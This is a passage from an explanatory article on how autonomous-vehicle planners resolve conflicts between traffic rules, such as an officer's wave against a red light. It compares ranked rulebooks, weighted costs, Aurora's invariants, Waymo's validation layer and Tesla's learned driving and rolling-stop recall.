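If the junction is clear, waiting scores (0,1,0,1) and going scores (0,0,1,0). Going violates "stop at red" more than waiting does, but it violates the higher-ranked "obey the officer" less, so it is at least as good as waiting. Waiting is not at least as good as going, because it violates "obey the officer" more and the two options tie on the only higher rule, "no collision", so the car goes.

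Because every pair of these rules is ranked, we can take a shortcut by comparing the scores from the top and stopping at the first difference. Mathematicians call this lexicographic order because dictionaries order words the same way. Here the first difference is in the second row, so the red-light rule does not affect the result.

If going would cause a collision with cross traffic, it scores (1,0,1,0). The first difference is now in the top row, so the car waits, even though it is disobeying the officer. Under such a ranking, the car refuses an order when obeying would mean a worse breach of a higher-ranked rule than refusing would. The *Convention on Road Traffic* doesn't settle whether an officer's directions override the duty of care, but engineers have to settle it to rank these four rules fully. A passenger's wish to hurry belongs in the bottom row, where it can never override the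 red light.

A partial ranking can go wrong without anyone noticing, because a forgotten priority produces no error message. Suppose the engineers rank both "obey the officer" and "stop at red" below "no collision" but forget to rank them against each other. If an officer then waves the car through a red light, the rulebook has no ranking between going and waiting, so it allows the planner to do either. Censi and colleagues value this freedom because it leaves details that nobody cares about to the implementation, but whether to obey a police officer isn't such a detail.

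The yes-or-no scores also fail once the car has a third choice. Suppose the only cross traffic is a cyclist who will clear the junction in four seconds, and the light will stay red for another 40. The sensible plan is to wait four seconds and then go. If any delay counts as disobeying the officer, this plan scores 1 on the second rule, the same as staying until the light turns green. The tie is then broken by the next rule, "stop at red", so the car stays for the full 40 seconds. If the second rule instead scores the number of seconds the officer has to wait, the sensible plan scores 4 and staying scores 40, so the car goes after four seconds. Censi and colleagues make the same argument about speed limits. At a real junction, how the rules are scored would matter more than how they are ranked.

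### How a planner uses the ranking

Engineers call the search for the least bad path minimum-violation planning. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes the basic idea as giving the violation of each rule a penalty and minimising the penalties. According to Halder and colleagues, a common method for ranked rules is to solve one problem per rule, starting with the highest. The planner first finds the lowest collision score that any path can achieve and discards the paths that score worse. Among the remaining paths, it finds the lowest score for disobeying the officer and again discards those that score worse. It repeats this down the list, so a lower rule only affects the choice among paths left by the higher rules.

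The approach predates rulebooks. *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (2013) dealt with tasks that a vehicle cannot complete without breaking some safety rule. Its algorithm chose which rules to break and kept the violation as small as possible. It ran in simulation and on an autonomous golf cart at the National University of Singapore. The cart left its lane to overtake a stalled vehicle, then returned to the lane.

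Censi and colleagues tested their rulebooks on the planner for nuTonomy's research car, a Renault Zoe. In one test, the car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second when two vehicles seemed to appear about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving towards it at 1 metre per second. The test limited braking to 3.5 metres per second squared. Stopping would have taken $9.5^2/(2\times3.5)$, or about 12.9 metres, so the car had to hit something.

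When a vehicle came toward the car the wrong way, the planner, using a single rule that scored the expected speed at impact, swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to slow down. The engineers then split the rule in two and made it more important to avoid collisions that would be the car's own fault than collisions caused by others. With this ranking, the planner stayed in its lane and hit the oncoming vehicle at a higher expected speed. The ranking worked as intended, but it put blame above the force of the crash. Censi and colleagues accept that engineers shouldn't decide this, and they want priorities on safety and liability to come from national or global regulation after a public debate.

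In another test, the car passed a stationary vehicle. When the clearance rule outranked the lane-keeping rule, the planner crossed the lane boundary. With the order reversed, it stayed in the lane and passed closer than the clearance rule allowed. These tests show that changing the ranking changes the path as intended, but they give no failure rates and don't show how often a given ranking produces good driving.

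### Why not give each rule a weight?

The most common alternative is simpler. Engineers give every rule a weight, multiply each violation score by its weight and add up the results:

$$J(x)=\sum_i w_i\,r_i(x)$$

Here $r_i(x)$ is the score of path $x$ on rule $i$, $w_i$ is the weight of that rule, and the planner picks the path with the lowest total $J$.

When each rule is scored only as kept or broken, weights can reproduce a ranking exactly. The weights 8, 4, 2 and 1 work for the four rules because each is larger than the sum of those below it. Waiting breaks the second and fourth rules, for a penalty of 4 + 1 = 5, and going breaks only the third, for a penalty of 2, so the car goes. If cross traffic is coming, going also breaks the first rule, which raises its penalty to 8 + 2 = 10, and the car waits.

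Weighting the rules stops working when a penalty can grow. Suppose "make progress" counts seconds of delay, and the car is at an ordinary red light with no officer present. After three seconds, the penalty for delay is 3, while the penalty for running the light is only 2. If engineers raise the weight on the red light to 60, a 90-second light still outweighs it. If they raise it to 10,000, they must also raise the weights on the officer and on collisions, and smaller gains from comfort or a shorter route may also count in favor of running the light. Halder and colleagues add that good weights depend heavily on the situation, that people easily misinterpret them, and that scores in different units often have to be rescaled first. If the rules are ranked instead, with the red light above progress, no time saving can justify running the light.

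In general, no single number can reproduce a ranking when the scores vary continuously. Halder and colleagues therefore round each score to a limited number of levels and pack the results into one number. They use binary digits, but the same idea works with decimal digits. If each rule scores from 0 to 9 and the highest-ranked rule takes the first digit, waiting becomes 0101 and going becomes 0010. The car chooses the option with the smaller number, so it goes. With cross traffic, going becomes 1010, and the car waits. Even the worst possible delay only raises the last digit to 9, without changing the digit before it.

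The rounding also helps with a less obvious weakness of strict rankings. Lower rules only matter when the options tie on the rules above them, and two continuous scores are hardly ever exactly equal. Suppose the top rule scores the probability of a collision, which is one in a million if the car goes and one in two million if it waits. Going is extremely safe, but waiting scores better, so the car ignores an officer who is waving it on. It would do the same at almost every junction. If the software rounds both risks to zero, the car obeys the officer. But then someone has to choose how much risk counts as zero, which is as much a judgement as choosing a weight.

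An advantage of weights is that they can express trade-offs. With only the four rules above, a car at a light stuck on red would wait forever if no officer came. The earlier calculation of how sure the car must be before it follows a wave also used weights, to compare a likely small loss with an unlikely large one. A ranking of yes-or-no scores cannot represent a probability of 0.99 that the person is an officer. Recent work on rulebooks, including *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026), takes risk into account. That paper also points out that the two methods belong to one family, since a weighted sum corresponds to giving all the rules the same rank.

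A sensible design can therefore use both rankings and weights. Censi and colleagues allow rules of equal rank to be combined using weights, and they tested this with a car that had to change lanes near a junction. The weight on sharp turns affected the car's path but couldn't override the higher-ranked rule against getting stuck behind an obstacle. The law already ranks an officer's instruction above a red light, so weights aren't needed there. Comfort, progress and lane choice are good candidates for weights.

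Ranked rules also take more computing. *Approximate solutions to games of ordered preference* (2025) says this has limited their use in systems that must respond in real time, and describes its own faster method only as potentially practical.

### Two hundred rules, vague words and trusted sensors

The usual complaint about exceptions is that they multiply, because every rule that an officer can contradict needs its own clause. A shared predicate such as $\text{directedToGo}$ keeps the list of authorised people in one place, but exceptions also need exceptions. For example, a car that an officer has waved on must still wait if a cyclist is in front of it. Halder and colleagues say that writing out every combination of conflicting rules in advance is cumbersome and often intractable. Sartor and Wyner accept that no list of abnormal situations can be complete, so they let the car add its own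 justification. This makes the list look complete, but only by leaving the hard decision for the car to make while driving.

A ranking also grows, but more slowly. In 2019 nuTonomy's rulebooks had about 15 rules for a limited area of operation. Censi and colleagues estimated that complete coverage of the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including "do not scare farm animals". Two hundred rules make 19,900 pairs, any of which might conflict. Sorting the rules into about a dozen groups, as they propose, leaves about 66 pairs of groups to rank. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) notes that the reasons for each choice must also be documented explicitly at the design stage.

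The right order can also change with the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for automated driving, ranks groups of rules and gives the example of an ambulance on duty, for which progress may outrank rules such as driving on the correct side of the road. The ranking itself then needs an exception. The benchmark also includes an algorithm that swaps the ranks of groups until the results best match human preferences about sample paths. This seems a reasonable way to rank comfort against progress, but it would be a bad way to rank an officer's instruction against a red light, because the people stating their preferences cannot change the law.

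*An ontology-based model for handling rule exceptions in traffic scenes* (2022) argues that a model can hardly learn exceptions from statistics alone, without knowledge of the world and of norms. Writing exceptions down also avoids the need for thousands of recordings, since an engineer can add one for officers' instructions in an afternoon.

Vague legal terms are a harder problem. Dutch law requires drivers to stop at a yellow light unless they are so close that stopping isn't reasonably possible. The instruction in Highway Code rule 171 is to wait for a "safe gap". A program needs a number for each of these, and that number becomes the company's interpretation of the law. Some of the law also comes from court decisions rather than the written rules. The Dutch rules didn't specify which duty takes priority when the ordinary right-of-way rules conflict with the duty to give way during special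 manoeuvres such as reversing or changing lanes. The country's Supreme Court decided in 2002 that the special duty does, so a programmer who read only the regulations would have missed that ranking.

Companies have to interpret the law because a UN regulation requires automated lane-keeping systems to comply with the traffic rules of the country they are in. A contribution on German traffic law in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) raises the problem of how developers can show that the coded meaning matches a legal expert's reading when there are far too many test drives for an expert to watch. One partial answer is to have experts judge a sample. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) describes how Bhuiyan encoded the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia, in a defeasible logic, simulated a number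 of overtaking scenarios and had experts in the field interpret them. This method can catch a wrong threshold in an ordinary scene, but it will miss errors in scenes that nobody simulated.

None of this logic can correct perception errors. Sartor and Wyner assume that the car can trust its sensors. Manas and Paschke assume that the software has correctly detected the exceptional situation, though they acknowledge that this may not always be true. Perception may also leave out facts that the rules depend on. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports on a Chinese competition in which 20 automated driving systems drove on real roads among simulated traffic while a monitor checked them for violations. The results suggested that many systems represent other road users mainly as physical objects, without recording who has legal priority over whom. A planner that receives only an object's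 size and position can avoid hitting an officer but cannot apply a rule about officers.

The effect of failing to detect an officer also depends on the traffic light. Prolog treats "there is no exception" as true whenever it fails to find one. This default is fairly safe at a red light, because a car that misses the officer's wave stays where it is. At a green light, a car that misses an officer's raised arm follows its rules and drives into the junction.

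NuTonomy presented explicit rules as a way to diagnose a car's mistakes. *How do you teach a driverless car to drive?* (Welsh, 2017) describes the hierarchy of rules in the company's Singapore taxi trial, with "don't hit pedestrians" at the top and a comfortable ride among the first things to give up. After a low-speed accident, its chief operating officer, Doug Parker, said that the company wanted to be able to ask why a car had made the wrong decision, and that "With formal logic, it's very easy." This is believable for the step from facts to action, because engineers can see which rule determined the car's action. But if the car drove on because its cameras never recognised an officer, every rule will appear satisfied in the log, and the engineers will have to look for the fault in perception, where nuTonomy too relied on machine learning for many tasks.

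## Aurora: fixed rules around a learned planner

Aurora Innovation, a Pittsburgh company whose driverless trucks haul freight across the southern United States, uses far fewer written rules than nuTonomy did. A learned model does most of the driving, and a small set of rules limits what it may choose. Chief executive Chris Urmson calls this combination "Verifiable AI" in *Aurora’s Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving* (2024). His example of a written rule is that the truck must stop at red lights.

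Urmson thinks a planner made only of rules is bound to fail, and gives the example of a truck changing lanes on a freeway. The truck can move over if the next lane is empty, but not if a vehicle is alongside. If the gap is small, the right choice depends on whether the driver behind has slowed down to make room and how close the truck's exit is. The traffic code doesn't cover such judgments. But Urmson considers some of its rules clear enough to write into the software, and he calls these written rules invariants. Every path the planner selects must satisfy them.

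### Proposing paths and ranking them

Drew Bagnell, a co-founder of Aurora, describes the company's planner in *AI Alignment* (2024). One part proposes many paths the truck could take, and another scores them. The truck starts along the path with the best score, and the planner repeats the process with new sensor data many times a second. At a red light, the planner therefore repeatedly chooses to wait, and an officer's wave can change its next choice.

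Some requirements apply when the planner proposes paths, so it leaves out any path that the truck's steering, throttle and brakes could not follow. More complex requirements apply during ranking, because it is hard to make a generative model satisfy them. Bagnell compares the problem to image generators drawing hands with the wrong number of fingers. One ranking requirement is that the truck must not avoid an expected collision by causing another. That requirement would also give the truck grounds to ignore an officer who waved it into a cyclist.

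The ranking stage is also a convenient place to enforce invariants, which Bagnell defines, as computer scientists do, as properties that hold at the start and that every later step preserves. To preserve an invariant such as stopping at red lights, the planner has to act well before the stop line. A truck travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 3 metres per second squared needs $20^2/(2\times3)$, or about 67 metres, to stop. If it is still at full speed 50 metres from a red light, none of its paths satisfies the rule, so the planner has to avoid getting into that position. A yellow light gives it enough warning to do so, but an officer who steps into the road and raises an arm does not. The *Convention on Road Traffic* excuses drivers who can no longer stop safely.

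### Learning rewards from expert drivers

The score of a path is its reward, a number for how good the path is in the current scene. Aurora's engineers don't write most of these rewards by hand. They record expert drivers and fit a function that makes the paths those drivers took as probable as possible. Bagnell says this relies on the maximum-entropy model of decision making, in which the probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of its reward:

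$$P(x)=\frac{e^{R(x)}}{\sum_y e^{R(y)}}$$

Here $R(x)$ is the reward of path $x$, and the sum runs over all the proposed paths. The same formula turns a gesture classifier's scores into probabilities. Entropy measures how evenly probabilities are spread. Many sets of probabilities would match the drivers' average behaviour, and the model uses the most even one because it adds the fewest assumptions to the recordings. The relative probability of two paths depends only on the difference between their rewards, so a path whose reward is one point higher is 2.72 times as probable as the other, whether the rewards are 1 and 2 or 101 and 102.

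Suppose an officer is waving the truck through a red light and the planner has three possible paths, with invented rewards of 1 for waiting, 3 for going and 0.5 for creeping over the line. The exponentials of these rewards are 2.72, 20.09 and 1.65, which add up to 24.45, so the probability of going is 20.09/24.45, or 82%.

| Path | Reward | Learned model alone | With a red-light invariant | With an officer exception |
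|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1 | 11% | 100% | 11% |
| Go | 3 | 82% | 0% | 82% |
| Creep over the line | 0.5 | 7% | 0% | 7% |

The 82% is the model's estimate of how often an expert would go in this scene, not the chance that the truck will go. The truck goes every time because it takes the path with the highest reward. This is better than drawing a path at random ten times a second, because the planner would then pick the creeping path at least once in about half of all seconds.

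Fitting the rewards means correcting them whenever a recording disagrees. Suppose the rewards start at these values but the recorded driver waited. For each path, the procedure takes 1 if the driver chose it and 0 if not, subtracts the model's probability, and adds the result to the reward. Waiting gains 0.89, going loses 0.82 and creeping loses 0.07. The model's probability of going falls from 82% to 52%, and after a few more recordings like this one, waiting has the highest reward. (Real systems usually take smaller steps, and each correction also changes the rewards in similar scenes.)

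Scenes with an officer are hard for this method to learn because they are so rare. Suppose the model's description of a scene contains nothing about officers, and the recordings include 10,000 red lights that otherwise look alike. The drivers waited at 9,999 of them and went at one, where an officer was waving. The best fit reproduces these frequencies, so it assigns going a probability of 0.01% and a reward about 9.2 points below that of waiting. In effect, the model treats a correct decision as a mistake. If the description does include the officer, the model can learn separate rewards for that scene, but only from one example.

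When expert driving is unavailable or not informative enough, Bagnell explains, Aurora can add examples by having people label simulated scenes. The planner can also learn from their judgements that one choice is better than another, in which case the same formula applies to two paths at a time. If going has a reward of 3 and waiting has a reward of 1, the formula gives an 88% chance that going is preferred. Labellers could mark "go" as the better choice in simulated junctions with officers in them. Aurora's *Capability Spotlight* describes similar work on emergency vehicles, where the company turned recorded encounters into simulations and generated thousands of variations.

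### What happens when the officer waves

Excluding a path is equivalent to giving it a reward of minus infinity, since $e^{-\infty}$ is zero. An unqualified red-light invariant excludes going and creeping, because both cross the line on red, and leaves only waiting. Raising the reward for going from 3 to 3,000 would not change this. At an ordinary red light this is the desired result, because nothing the model has learned about saving time can take the truck over the line. But the truck also disobeys the officer, because nothing ranks above an unqualified invariant, whereas the ranked rules of the previous section put "obey the officer" above "stop at red".

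The engineers can instead make the invariant apply only while no authorised person is directing the truck to go. When the officer waves, all three paths become available again and the truck goes.

However, the truck goes only because going has the highest reward. If training had left going with a reward of 0, the truck would stay stopped when the officer waved it on, even with a correctly written exception. The red-light formula with an officer exception had the same gap. Here the engineers can close the gap with a second rule, or with enough labelled examples to give going the highest reward.

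The truck's safety at red lights now also depends on how well it recognises officers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a fleet stops at 100,000 red lights where someone is standing near the road but nobody is directing traffic. If the software mistakes one in 10,000 of these people for an officer waving the truck on, it will lift the invariant ten times, and a model that has learned to obey officers will probably go each time. Without the exception, no truck would go unless it mistook red for green, an error the invariant doesn't catch in either case. The software should therefore need much stronger evidence to lift the invariant than to choose a lane. The threshold of about 0.999 calculated earlier for following a wave would make sense here.

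### The argument over end-to-end learning

In an end-to-end system, a single learned model turns sensor data into driving commands. Urmson predicts that developers who rely on this alone will have to keep fixing bad habits one at a time. For example, human drivers often roll through stop signs, so a model that copies them does too. The developers then add code that forces a full stop, and later more code for the next bad habit, until nobody can maintain the result. He expects that any system described as end-to-end will not be end-to-end in practice.

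*AI Transparency* (Bagnell, 2024) makes a different argument, that faults are easier to find in Aurora's planner than in a fully end-to-end system. Bagnell says Aurora built and extensively tested end-to-end driving itself. If such a system fails to move at a green light, engineers can only collect more data, retrain it and hope that fixes the problem. Aurora's planner uses internal predictions that people can check, such as the colour of the light and what other drivers will do next. Engineers can therefore find out whether the truck failed to detect the signal, misclassified its colour, predicted that another car would run a red light, or interpreted the scene correctly but still chose the wrong action.

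The same approach would help engineers work out why a truck did not follow an officer's signals. They would check whether the software detected a person, recognised the person's authority, classified the gesture correctly and lifted the invariant. If it did all of these, they would check whether the learned rewards favoured waiting.

Bagnell also claims that checking each prediction separately takes exponentially less data. Ten yes-or-no facts about a scene have 1,024 combinations, but checking them one at a time takes only 20 cases. This works if the errors in one prediction don't depend on the rest of the scene, but errors in predictions about officers often do. In Waymo's May 2026 collision, the car read the officer's signal correctly, but crossing traffic then hid him from it, so testing gesture recognition at an empty junction would not have revealed the problem.

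Aurora is arguing for its own product, and its posts give no failure rates for the end-to-end versions it tried. Its arguments are still fairly persuasive about diagnosis, but less so about rare scenes. In a scene that nobody foresaw, a fixed rule applies whether or not it makes sense, while a learned model may do something sensible.

Bagnell takes nearly the opposite view. He says that many invariants exist for very rare scenes, such as a vehicle driving the wrong way on an interstate, because learning is weakest there and even expert drivers may never have met one, so the rule supplies what the recordings lack. That seems right when the engineers foresaw the scene and the correct response doesn't depend on anything the rule leaves out. The officer at the red light is also rare and easy to foresee, but a rule that mentions only the light leads to the wrong response.

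Urmson describes invariants as very clear rules that every driver must comply with, but that description is too strong for red lights. The model code for US states makes an exception for a police officer's directions, and most states let drivers turn right on red after stopping. Bagnell's example of an invariant, "don't depart the roadway", has a similar problem. American traffic codes generally exclude the shoulder from the roadway, yet Aurora's trucks may pull onto the shoulder when something breaks. Either Aurora's software defines "roadway" more broadly or the rule has an exception. An officer at a crash scene might also wave the truck across a grass verge.

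The objection about brittleness is therefore a good reason to write the exceptions carefully, but a weaker reason to give up the invariants, because a fully learned planner would still have few examples of officers directing traffic to learn from.

### What Aurora has said about officers

Neither Urmson's post nor Bagnell's post on alignment explains how the red-light invariant applies when an officer is directing traffic, or whether it has any exceptions. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes the same design, in which stopping at red is an invariant and the rest comes from expert driving, but it doesn't answer either question. Its list of driving skills includes intersections, construction and emergency vehicles, but not people directing traffic. Bagnell cites an Aurora patent, but as an example of the propose-and-rank design.

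Aurora's work with police mostly concerns other encounters. Its *Collaborating with first responders* mentions more than 800 road tests with first responders, including practice at pulling trucks over, and says that police feedback influenced the design. It doesn't mention hand signals. Aurora also has a plan for first responders dealing with its trucks, which Texas Department of Public Safety's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists alongside other developers' plans. According to the safety report, the plan covers how to identify the truck, check that it is immobilised, find its documents and contact the company. An officer would need little of this to wave a truck through a junction, because most of it applies once the truck has stopped.

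The nearest thing to evidence is an encounter described in Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Aurora’s Driverless Trucks Prep for April Milestone* (2025), when Aurora still had backup drivers in its trucks. A truck came upon a funeral procession, with a police motorcycle directing traffic. It slowed down and sent a query to a remote agent, who looked at the scene and advised it to proceed. Urmson told investors that cases like this gave the company confidence in the truck's behaviour "even in the rarest surface street scenarios".

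The article doesn't mention a red light, so the case doesn't show an officer's instruction overriding an invariant. It does suggest that the software didn't rely only on its own interpretation of what the officer wanted. Aurora's *Teleassist* describes a similar planned response, in which the truck stops at a junction and waits until a remote agent sees that a traffic guard is sending vehicles down another street.

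Aurora could build the officer exception by lifting the invariant only after a remote agent confirms that an officer is waving the truck on. This would protect against false detections but delay the truck's response to the officer. It is unclear whether Aurora does this. The safety report says that the truck acts on a remote agent's suggestion "only if and when it can do so safely", so the software can reject a suggestion, but the report doesn't specify whether the software would reject one because of a red light.

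The question has become more pressing as Aurora has taken drivers out of its trucks. The company began driverless freight runs in May 2025. FreightWaves' *Aurora races toward scale with new driverless hardware* reports that Aurora's trucks had covered nearly 440,000 driverless miles by the end of June 2026 and that its network has ten routes. *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that the second-generation trucks have nobody behind the wheel. A member of the roadside assistance team may ride in the rear seat on some trips, but not to drive or supervise the driving.

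This record contains little information about officers at red lights. The safety report describes routes between terminals outside dense urban areas, chosen partly to limit driving on non-highway roads. If a truck encountered an officer directing traffic at a junction once in 50,000 miles (an invented rate), the whole record would include about nine such encounters, far too few to establish a low error rate.

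An outside audit doesn't settle the matter either. Truck News' *Third-party audit endorses Aurora's autonomous trucking safety case* reports that Edge Case, an engineering firm, spent three months reviewing Aurora's argument that its trucks are acceptably safe. The firm found the argument well structured and in line with industry practice. It examined a sample of the supporting evidence, which may not have included anything about officers. Urmson sits on Edge Case's board, though Aurora says he had no part in selecting the project or in the findings.

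### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, published in December 2025, describes a broadly similar arrangement, in which a large learned model generates paths and a separate layer in the car verifies them. One component combines camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions. Another is a vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, for scenes that need more interpretation. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning on a road whose lanes are otherwise clear, and the vision-language model can prompt the car to turn around or take another route. An officer in an empty junction poses a similar problem, because the car must understand what the officer means to choose correctly.

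Waymo's model also produces explicit descriptions of objects, their attributes and the road layout, which Waymo says allow it to check correctness and safety while the car is driving. Bagnell makes the same point about Aurora's rules, since software can't enforce a rule about the roadway without representing the roadway.

Aurora names stopping at red as one of its rules, but Waymo doesn't list what its validation layer checks, so it is even harder to work out how its cars would respond to an officer. If the layer contains a red-light rule with no exceptions, it will reject the correct path whenever an officer waves the car through a red light, even if the vision-language model has interpreted the gesture correctly. If the layer checks only for physical danger, it will let the car follow the officer, but it won't stop the car from running an ordinary red light at an empty junction.

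Aurora's planner also differs from Waymo's in its training, which relies mainly on expert human drivers. Waymo used to depend heavily on manual driving too, but says its driverless mileage now far exceeds its manual mileage. A model called the Critic searches the driverless trips for poor behaviour, and Waymo generates better alternatives for the car to learn from. With well over 100 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars must have met far more officers than Aurora's trucks have. But the Critic and the driving model derive from the same foundation model, so they may make the same mistakes. If neither recognises a man in a dark jacket as a police officer, the car will ignore him and the Critic will not flag the error.

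Waymo's collision in May 2026 happened five months after the post. If the validation layer was running, it accepted the path that took the car past the stop line without the officer's permission. That would make sense if the layer checked the path only against what the sensors could detect at the time, because the other vehicle was still out of view. An invariant like Aurora's would have failed in the same way unless it could use a stored record of the officer's order.

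## Tesla: owner settings and driving learned from data

Tesla's engineers once wrote a rule that let a car pass a stop sign without stopping if its owner had turned on a setting, whereas Aurora's engineers wrote one to stop their trucks from running red lights. Tesla's function, called "rolling stop", was part of Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, a driver-assistance system that Tesla was testing with a limited group of owners. FSD Beta needed a human driver to supervise it, so it was not an ADS.

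### A setting for rolling through stop signs

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), in which Tesla reported the defect, lists seven conditions for a rolling stop. The function had to be on in the car's FSD profile settings. The car had to be approaching an all-way stop, where every road has a stop sign, at less than 5.6 miles per hour. The software had to detect no relevant moving cars near the junction, and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists. Visibility had to be sufficient, and every road into the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less. If any condition was not met, the car came to a complete stop.

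Six of the conditions describe the scene, and they make some sense. A car moving at 5.6 miles per hour (2.5 metres per second) and braking at 3 metres per second squared stops in about a metre. Tesla introduced the function in October 2020 and, 15 months later, knew of no related collisions or injuries.

But if the software fails to detect a cyclist, it treats the cyclist as absent. A human driver who rolls through a stop sign risks missing a cyclist once, while a setting that allows rolling stops repeats that risk across a fleet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50,000 cars each roll through two junctions a day, and that the software misses a cyclist who is there once in every million rolling stops. The fleet would make 100,000 rolling stops a day and miss a cyclist about every ten days.

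The seventh condition, the owner's choice, has no legal effect. Green Car Reports pointed out that rolling through a stop sign breaks the law in most states. Unlike a police officer, a car's owner cannot excuse a driver from obeying the sign, so Tesla had written a precise exception that traffic law didn't contain.

Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022 to discuss the function, then decided to disable it through a software update. The recall covered 53,822 cars. In its recall letter, NHTSA said that failing to stop at a stop sign can increase the risk of a crash. NHTSA argued from safety because it regulates vehicles, while the states write and enforce traffic law. If Tesla had proved that its rolling stops were as safe as full stops, NHTSA's argument would have failed, but the rolling stops would still have been illegal.

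### Speed profiles

Disabling the function didn't end the incomplete stops. A year later Tesla recalled all 362,758 cars with FSD Beta, for reasons that included failing to stop completely and not always following speed limits (Fortune, 2023).

Tesla still lets drivers choose how assertively the car drives, now through named speed profiles in its current system, FSD (Supervised). In October 2025 Tesla added a profile called Mad Max, which drives faster and changes lanes more often than the Hurry profile. Drivers soon reported that cars using it exceeded posted speed limits.

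A driver who selects a fast profile is in much the same position as one who sets cruise control above the limit, and is responsible for the speeding even though the car does the driving. Reed and colleagues would let an automated vehicle exceed the limit when complying is riskier. Speeding under a fast profile doesn't depend on that comparison of risks, since the driver may simply be in a hurry.

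Nobody on board can take that responsibility in Tesla's Robotaxis, which run on ADS. The *ODI Resume* (2026), from NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation (ODI), describes a petition alleging that these cars exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA estimates that the petition concerns about 1,000 cars and counts four incidents, none of them a crash. The petitioner supplied three videos. This is thin evidence, and NHTSA has not yet decided whether to investigate. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the decision is due around 21 January 2027, and that videos from the service's launch in Austin in June 2025 also showed cars over the limit. If the allegation is true, the choice to speed was Tesla's, whether its engineers made it deliberately or the software learned it from human drivers.

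Tesla has promised that its cars in Europe will go no more than 10% over the speed limit, according to *Teslas robottaxi under lupp*, a Swedish news report from Dagens PS. Braking distance and impact energy grow with the square of speed, so both are 21% higher at 10% over the limit than at the limit. The cap also depends on the software reading the sign correctly. If it misreads a 50 km/h sign as 70, the cap allows 77 km/h. In tests in Belgium and Denmark, according to the same report, the cars had trouble reading speed limits.

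Tesla, like the car's owner, cannot suspend traffic law. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, was asked in December 2025 whether drivers could text while using FSD and replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". Texting at the wheel is illegal in nearly every US state, and a driver cannot use Musk's answer as a defence.

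### Learning the officer exception from examples

Engineers wrote the rolling-stop function as a list of conditions, so they could find it and switch it off. Much of Tesla's later software has no such list. With version 12 of FSD, which reached ordinary customers in early 2024, Tesla replaced most of its hand-written code for city driving with a neural network trained end to end on video clips.

In the simplest form of this training, each example pairs what the cameras recorded with what the driver did next. The model gives every possible action a probability, and training adjusts the model to reduce a total penalty:

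$$L=-\sum_i \ln P(a_i\mid s_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is the scene in example $i$, $a_i$ is the driver's action, and $P(a_i\mid s_i)$ is the probability that the model gave that action. The penalty is close to zero if this probability was close to one, and large if it was close to zero. The formula is the same for lawful and unlawful actions.

The model can learn the officer exception because linking an officer's wave to going reduces the penalty.

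Suppose that in 10,000 approaches to a red light, drivers crossed once on an officer's order and five times illegally, and waited the other 9,994 times. If the model doesn't represent the officer, it has six examples of crossing on red, five of them illegal. The best it can do is give crossing a probability of 0.06% at every red light, for a total penalty of about 50.5.

A model that recognises the officer can predict the lawful crossing almost perfectly, which reduces the penalty to about 43.0. That reduction averages 0.00075 per approach over the 10,000 approaches. Training therefore favours learning about officers only slightly, and a small improvement in ordinary steering might reduce the penalty far more. Ordinary test scores hardly reveal the failure either, because a model that waits at every red light does what the law requires in 9,999 of the 10,000 approaches and disobeys the officer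 in the other one.

A model that gives crossing a probability of 0.06% will still wait if it always takes the most probable action. The five illegal crossings become dangerous if they happened in similar circumstances. Suppose eight of the 10,000 approaches were at one badly timed light where drivers lose patience, and all five illegal crossings happened there. A model that can recognise that junction will give crossing a probability of five in eight, or 62.5%, and run the light.

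A filter for the training data has to separate lawful crossings from unlawful ones, because deleting every crossing on red would also delete those an officer ordered. Suppose a company has 10 million approaches in the same proportions, and its filter recognises 80% of the genuine orders but misclassifies 1% of the illegal crossings as lawful.

| What the driver did at the red light | All recordings | Every crossing deleted | Crossings kept only if the filter finds an officer |
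|---|---|---|---|
| Waited | 9,994,000 | 9,994,000 | 9,994,000 |
| Crossed on an officer's order | 1,000 | 0 | 800 |
| Crossed illegally | 5,000 | 0 | 50 |

In the last column, 94% of the 850 crossings are lawful, compared with 17% in the original recordings. The company can then train the model on these scenes more often than they occur on the road, though this also repeats the 50 unlawful crossings.

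The remedy is less circular than it looks, because recognising officers is easier for the filter than for the car it helps to train. The filter can run for minutes on a large computer, use what happened after the crossing, and send doubtful cases to a person. The car has to decide within a second or two, using only what has happened so far.

A model can still learn the wrong reason to go from clean examples. When an officer waves a line of cars through, most drivers are following another car, so the model may learn to go at red when the car ahead goes. It would then obey officers in most recordings, but it would also follow a driver who was running the light. Engineers can test for this in simulation by removing the officer from a recorded scene and leaving everything else unchanged. If the car still goes, it wasn't responding to the officer. Waymo's 2019 video couldn't provide this check.

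The best argument for learned driving is that a model can pick up clues an engineer would struggle to define, such as other drivers obeying the person in the junction, and clues no engineer has thought of. It can also respond to a scene nobody wrote a rule for, such as a farmer holding back traffic while cattle cross.

Tesla also has an unusually large number of cars to learn from. According to NHTSA, almost 2.9 million Teslas in the US are equipped with FSD. If one in 100 of them met someone directing traffic each day (an invented rate), that would be about 29,000 encounters a day. Tesla would still have to find these encounters and work out which drivers did the right thing. A driver who presses the accelerator while FSD waits at a red light may be correcting a car that has failed to respond to an officer waving it through, or may just be impatient.

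### The investigation of traffic violations

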